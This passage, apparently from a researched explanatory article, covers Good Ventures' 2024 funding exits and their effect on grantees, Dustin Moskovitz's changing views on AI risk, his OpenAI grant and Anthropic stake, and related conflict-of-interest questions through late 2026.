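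Other commenters gave more concrete reasons to tolerate odd ideas. One said that campaigns to improve the lives of farmed chickens existed before effective altruists funded them, but that work on stunning shrimp before slaughter got money only because the movement was willing to look strange. The commenter added that Wild Animal Initiative had grown out of ideas most people find bizarre, but that outsiders now see it as an ordinary scientific research group. Another noted that the previous year's bad press had mostly concerned FTX and AI risk, which Good Ventures was not abandoning. Moskovitz granted that bad press would continue, but expected less of it if he funded fewer things.

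Adding donors also might not spread the risk as hoped, because another funder might care less than Moskovitz about the movement's reputation and fund projects more carelessly, as one commenter thought FTX had done. Moskovitz replied only that spreading the work among funders would reduce some of the risks, some of the time. He cared at least as much about sharing the work of making and defending decisions.

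Habryka held Open Philanthropy partly responsible for the shortage of donors. For years he had worked on projects, including Lightspeed Grants, that helped Tallinn and potentially others give money away. He said Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on them and had declined to pay for their development, though he conceded that it was not crazy to expect Tallinn to pay. Moskovitz said he was sorry if staff had discouraged Habryka and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time lost. FTX's arrival had made Moskovitz think that more funders were coming, and its collapse left him preoccupied with the problem again.

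### What happened to the grantees

Animal groups quickly found a replacement funder. The Navigation Fund, a new foundation backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, made a non-binding commitment to sustain, through the end of 2026, the recurring grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal team could no longer support. No full list of these grantees is public, reportedly because at least one charity thought being named would hurt its reputation.

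Wild Animal Initiative, which studies how to improve the lives of wild animals, had relied on Open Philanthropy for about half of its budget of roughly $4 million. Its grant ran until June 2026, so it had about two years' notice, and the Navigation Fund planned to add around $1 million for the following six months. The charity did not want to depend on a single large funder again, so it still expected to cut its budget by about 40 percent, mainly by giving 50 to 80 percent less to academic researchers. A wild animal programme at New York University had money only until August 2025. The Navigation Fund extended this by a year and a half, at about $200,000 a year.

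Few others described their losses in public, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a forum post written a few months after the announcement. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had published studies of shrimp and farmed insects, was an exception. The Navigation Fund covered its insect work through 2026, but its other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding. A Rethink Priorities staff member also thought it had lost significant funding for research on digital sentience, though he called this speculative. The organisation kept working on digital consciousness and farmed insects, and its co-founder Marcus Davis included both in its plans for 2026.

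Open Philanthropy had already begun to withdraw from Lightcone before June 2024. In 2023 it recommended $2.96 million for Lightcone over two years: $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. Habryka said this cut was much of the reason he stopped work on Lightspeed. The 2024 decision then ruled out future funding for LessWrong as well.

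Late that year, in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone asked the public for about $3 million to cover the next twelve months. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes a passage giving Lightcone's view that most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. If so, the donors clearly overruled their own paid advisers, but the claim comes from Lightcone, which lost the money.

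Lightcone had lost two of its three biggest funders, but it still had the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money. It survived and later built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. It also continued to rely on public appeals. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows about $1.46 million raised towards a goal of $2 million.

Habryka had expected the exits to put off donors such as McCaleb, but McCaleb's foundation rescued much of the animal work. Moskovitz had hoped for a broader base of funders, but Wild Animal Initiative and Rethink Priorities mostly replaced one large donor with another that made a shorter commitment.

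### The partial reversal of October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Berger updated his original post to say that Good Ventures was now open to supporting Open Philanthropy's recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided which team would handle digital minds or whether to invite applications.

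Berger gave no reason for the change. One plausible explanation is that digital minds had become a much less eccentric subject. In *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, zdgroff (2025) noted that 22 of the 123 pages in Anthropic's published report on its Claude 4 models dealt with whether the models might deserve moral concern. Other funders had also entered the field. The same post, published in May 2025, announced a consortium of the Navigation Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, to fund research and applied work on AI sentience.

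Berger did not think the update changed much, because Open Philanthropy could increasingly send good proposals to other donors. But people working on digital minds had needed those donors for more than a year because Good Ventures would not fund their work.

It is not publicly clear how much Good Ventures has given to these areas since. The largest visible call for digital minds proposals in 2026 again came from Longview Philanthropy. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in July, offered typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million for applied work, plus fellowships for researchers and people changing careers. The request does not list Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving as a funder. The Navigation Fund's commitment to the animal groups runs out at the end of 2026, and it had planned to decide late that year whether to renew it.

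## What has Moskovitz said about AI risk, and what happened to his Anthropic stake?

Moskovitz once thought that AI risk was science fiction. He now thinks that the leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, should slow down. His money funded a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and an early investment in Anthropic. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit that they have not named. They will not profit personally from the shares, but outsiders cannot tell who controls the shares or where the proceeds will go.

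### From "sci-fi" to short timelines

Moskovitz was investing in AI by 2012, in a start-up called Vicarious. Around then the couple began giving to groups close to effective altruism, where AI risk was already a large concern. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, from October 2025, he recalled dismissing the risk because he assumed that developers would build powerful AI on machines cut off from the internet and switch it off if anything went wrong. By 2025 he thought this was "so dumb". Companies connect their models to the internet almost immediately, and somebody had already built a bot called ChaosGPT and given it the goal of destroying the world.

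Moskovitz doubted the technology itself until at least 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model. He thought such models couldn't do maths and would never scale. He later reviewed statements like these, found he had been "totally wrong", and changed his mind. The couple had been funding AI safety since 2015, so for some years Moskovitz was paying for work on a technology he expected to stall. This fits Tuna's account of deferring to colleagues who were more worried than she was.

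By 2023 Moskovitz was both enthusiastic and worried about AI. In a June essay for Fortune, Moskovitz (2023) urged customers to demand a positive version of the future and technologists to build it. That summer he told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that he woke up every day amazed at what AI could do, "and also I hope it doesn't kill us" (*The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*). He called the risks very serious but thought them less likely than the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky does, whom he described as the most worried about AI.

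Moskovitz explained the danger of engineered disease first because more people agree about it. Someone trying to make a pathogen gets stuck at various points, and a capable language model could help them past each one. He said the models of 2023 helped only a little, but that in "another generation or two or three" they might help a great deal, even for people with no training in biology. Governments can restrict uranium to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but he saw no equivalent material in biology. He compared the problem to 3D-printed guns, which anyone can make with ordinary equipment.

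Moskovitz wanted safeguards in the models, mainly to buy time for better defences, and routine testing of blood and sewage to catch a new pathogen early. He compared AI in general to driving. People expect to reach their destination but still wear seatbelts, and licensing protects everyone else on the road. He told Ferriss that he put little weight on arguments about trillions of future people because he thought the threats were close enough to affect people alive now.

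A year later, in the forum argument over Good Ventures' exits, he objected to the idea that AI becomes dangerous only by becoming conscious. He wrote that "Terminator scenarios", in which it does, were "just one of a wide variety of ways AI can result in catastrophe". He later withdrew the comment, but the point matches what he had told Ferriss. A language model can help someone build a weapon without being conscious. In the same discussion he said AI safety deserved more of the couple's energy and attention "in this period of time".

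By October 2025, when he spoke to Stratechery, Moskovitz had stepped down as Asana's chief executive, partly to work on AI and pandemic risks. In the interview he called himself "pretty much a short timelines person", meaning he thinks very powerful AI may be close. He later added that he did not know what would happen, but his range of plausible dates included early ones, and he thought that was reason enough to act. He expected "something pretty bad" to happen. If humanity survived, he expected many competing AI systems and no single winner, because he didn't think any company had much of a technical lead to protect. One possible exception, he said, was a company such as Anthropic keeping its next coding model to itself and using it to build something.

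He also argued that slowing down made business sense, because a serious accident would frighten people away from AI and hurt both Asana and the AI companies. In his words, "the better way to go fast is to go slow". This works as advice to the whole industry, but a company that slows down alone takes on all the disadvantages and shares the benefit with rivals who didn't. Moskovitz seems aware of this, since he said he had come to appreciate "Moloch", effective altruists' name for competition that pushes everyone towards a result nobody wants.

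He was less specific about how governments should deal with that. He had not signed the letter calling for a pause in AI development, and said that only some effective altruists wanted one. He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had been involved in restrictions on chip exports, but said most of its other policy efforts had "gotten nowhere". He was impatient with complaints about a patchwork of AI regulations, asking, "Can we have one first?"

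Moskovitz made his bluntest statement when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. He told the New York Times that AI was moving too fast and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". Matrice Jacobine's LessWrong post *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) reproduces the opening of that story. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

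Moskovitz had already said in 2025 that AI development should be slower, so the change is smaller than it looks. But this time he named Anthropic. He still didn't say how much slower development should be, or who should make the companies comply.

A social media post claimed that he had tried to delay the share sale, but there is no other evidence for this. His statement to the Times was about the pace of AI development and did not mention the timing of the sale.

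### The grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy recommended the $30 million grant in 2017, when OpenAI was what The Chronicle of Philanthropy calls "a little-known nonprofit research lab". The grant provided $10 million a year in general support for three years. The partnership with OpenAI mattered more to Open Philanthropy than the money. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to help oversee its work on safety and governance, and he stayed until 2021, as Fortune (2025) reported.

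The couple's grant to OpenAI was meant to buy influence over how a leading lab developed AI, and by Moskovitz's later standard the results look poor. He told Stratechery that researchers had worried about GPT-2 because it sped up the race between AI companies, and he called it "the starting gun". OpenAI released GPT-2 while Karnofsky was on its board and the grant was still running. Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to the Times.

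This is a reason to doubt that a safety-minded funder can steer an AI company with a modest amount of money and one board seat. But it doesn't show that the grant caused the race. OpenAI might have built the same model without the grant, and Karnofsky may have prevented worse decisions that nobody outside the board heard about.

### The investment in Anthropic

The couple then backed a second company, Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Moskovitz was one of its first investors and became a board observer, which let him attend board meetings without a vote.

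Neither the amount Moskovitz invested in Anthropic nor the size of his stake is public. A wiki entry on him estimates that he put in $20 million to $50 million over the first two funding rounds and ended up with between 0.8 and 2.5 percent of the company. The range for the stake is so wide that it is little more than a guess. The Times says only that the stake would now be worth billions.

Moskovitz told the Times, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." Anthropic makes a similar case for itself. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that a careful company can succeed commercially and its rivals have to compete on safety too.

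The plan's weakness is that Anthropic can only set the example if it keeps up with its rivals, and doing so speeds up the race. In October 2025 Moskovitz described a "super real tension" in funding the labs, because money that makes models more capable may also make them more dangerous. He thought even direct safety research, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), carried some of that risk. He said that he and his colleagues talked about the tension a lot, and that he didn't "feel super resolved on" it.

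Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human help. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September.

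Moskovitz's own statement that day also suggests disappointment. If he invested to prevent racing and five years later has to ask Anthropic to stop racing, the investment has not achieved that part of its purpose. It may have achieved others. Anthropic could be racing more carefully than the company that would have taken its place, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

### Where the shares went

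Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, their spokesman, Mike Levine, told the Times. He declined to name the nonprofit.

The wiki entry instead dates the transfer to November 2025 and describes $500 million of shares as only a portion of the stake. Levine, who speaks for the couple, is the better authority on the date, and November may be when the news came out. Whether they gave away the whole stake matters more, because if they gave away only a portion, they still own the rest. The Times describes the transfer as covering their stake and doesn't mention a remainder.

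The transfer probably cost the couple billions on paper, since the shares rose so much afterwards. But they sacrificed less than most investors would have, because they had already promised to give away the vast majority of their wealth, and most of any profit would have gone to charity anyway. For donors like these, it matters more who decides how to use the money, which isn't publicly clear from the transfer.

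The nonprofit could be independent of the couple, an organisation they control, or a donor-advised fund. In the last two cases, Moskovitz and Tuna would still have a large say over when to sell the shares and what to fund. A rise in Anthropic's share price would then mean more money for the causes they support, though they could not spend any of it on themselves. Tax filings may not show which kind of nonprofit holds the stake, because usually only private foundations have to list the individual shares they own.

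Moskovitz also stayed connected to Anthropic after giving up the shares. He still called himself a board observer in October 2025, at least six months after the transfer. By November 2026 the Times described the role in the past tense, so he seems to have left it in between. An observer hears the company's plans and can argue with the people who make them, and that access could be as valuable as the shares to a funder of AI policy work.

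### The charge of a conflict of interest

Open Philanthropy was paying people to work on AI policy while its main funder owned part of an AI company. Brendan Bordelon brought this to wide attention in October 2023, when he reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics objected that an organisation with close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic was helping to staff the offices that might write the rules for both companies.

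Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy for years, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and later went to work at the company. When Moskovitz explained the bioweapons risk to Ferriss in 2023, he cited congressional testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The policies he favoured could also have helped Anthropic. A licensing system may make AI safer, but an established company can usually meet its requirements more easily than a new competitor. Limits on chip exports hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. In a related criticism, Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, told Moskovitz in their interview that he thought the Biden administration had accepted too much of the AI safety movement's rhetoric and had damaged relations with China as a result. Thompson added that a donor who gives effective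 altruists millions is "enabling the whole lot of them". Moskovitz answered that he and Tuna fund particular organisations for particular work, and that effective altruists disagree with one another about most of these issues.

That answers the complaint that he is responsible for everything the movement says, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest, which would exist even if every grant were well chosen. Coefficient Giving also can't say that its policy money has too little effect to matter, because Berger claimed in a 2024 post, quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, that without Open Philanthropy's AI grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act".

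The best defence is that the financial motive was weak. If the $500 million figure is roughly right, the shares were worth between 2 and 3 percent of the fortune the couple held personally and in their foundation in 2025. They were giving away more than the stake was worth every year. It would be odd to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety to raise the value of a stake that size, particularly when much of the work could lead to rules that cost Anthropic money. Bordelon's reporting showed that the funder had access to policymakers, but not that a fellow bent a rule in Anthropic's favour.

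A conflict of interest can still do harm even if nobody schemes, because an investor who likes a company's founders and knows their reasoning may trust them too easily. Moskovitz's criticism of Anthropic counts against this, but he made both of the calls for slower development described above after giving up the shares, so they are weaker evidence of how freely he would have spoken as an owner.

Coefficient Giving tells staff to refuse gifts from grantees where they politely can, to disclose any worth more than $50, and to get approval before taking outside payments. These are sensible precautions against a grantee buying an employee's favour, but they don't address the much larger problem of a donor's stake in one of the companies that the grants are supposed to make safer.

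### Giving away future shares

In October 2026 Coefficient Giving adopted a stronger safeguard for its investments in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. It sometimes makes these investments because some of the most important work happens at such companies. Its standard practice will now be to donate any shares it receives from them directly to the Against Malaria Foundation in Britain, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The stated purpose is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent". By default, neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies it funds.

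The malaria charity published this on 26 October, 24 days before Anthropic's shares began trading, but the practice does not appear to cover the Anthropic stake. The charity says the practice applies "going forward" to shares that Coefficient Giving receives from its own investments, and does not mention older holdings. The couple made the Anthropic investment themselves and had moved the shares to another nonprofit more than a year earlier. The practice also doesn't cover Good Ventures' older investment in Impossible Foods, because that company makes food.

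For new investments, this is a real improvement on what the couple did in 2025. The recipient is named, has no role in AI policy, and gets the shares immediately, so Coefficient Giving cannot wait for the price to rise. The words "standard" and "by default" leave room for exceptions. Good Ventures also keeps a small indirect interest in the shares, because it already pays for a lot of bed nets. If the malaria charity made a fortune from AI shares, Good Ventures could give it less and spend the difference elsewhere.

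The comparison makes the secrecy about the Anthropic shares harder to defend. If Coefficient Giving's policy work needs a named and unconnected recipient to be credibly independent, the same reasoning applies to a stake worth billions that belonged to its main funders. The couple may have a good reason for not naming the nonprofit, such as protecting it from too many requests, but they have not given one.

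Anthropic's employees have promised to give away billions, a larger source of money that may soon make the couple's old stake less important. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discusses Coefficient Giving as one of the organisations that could receive significant sums. Smith calls it "a favorite of Anthropic executives". Berger told him that "you don't necessarily want" AI companies regulating themselves, but such donations could make that position harder to hold. As the malaria charity describes it, the new practice covers shares that Coefficient Giving gets by investing, but not shares that Anthropic's staff donate or the advice that Coefficient Giving gives to donors who still own their shares.
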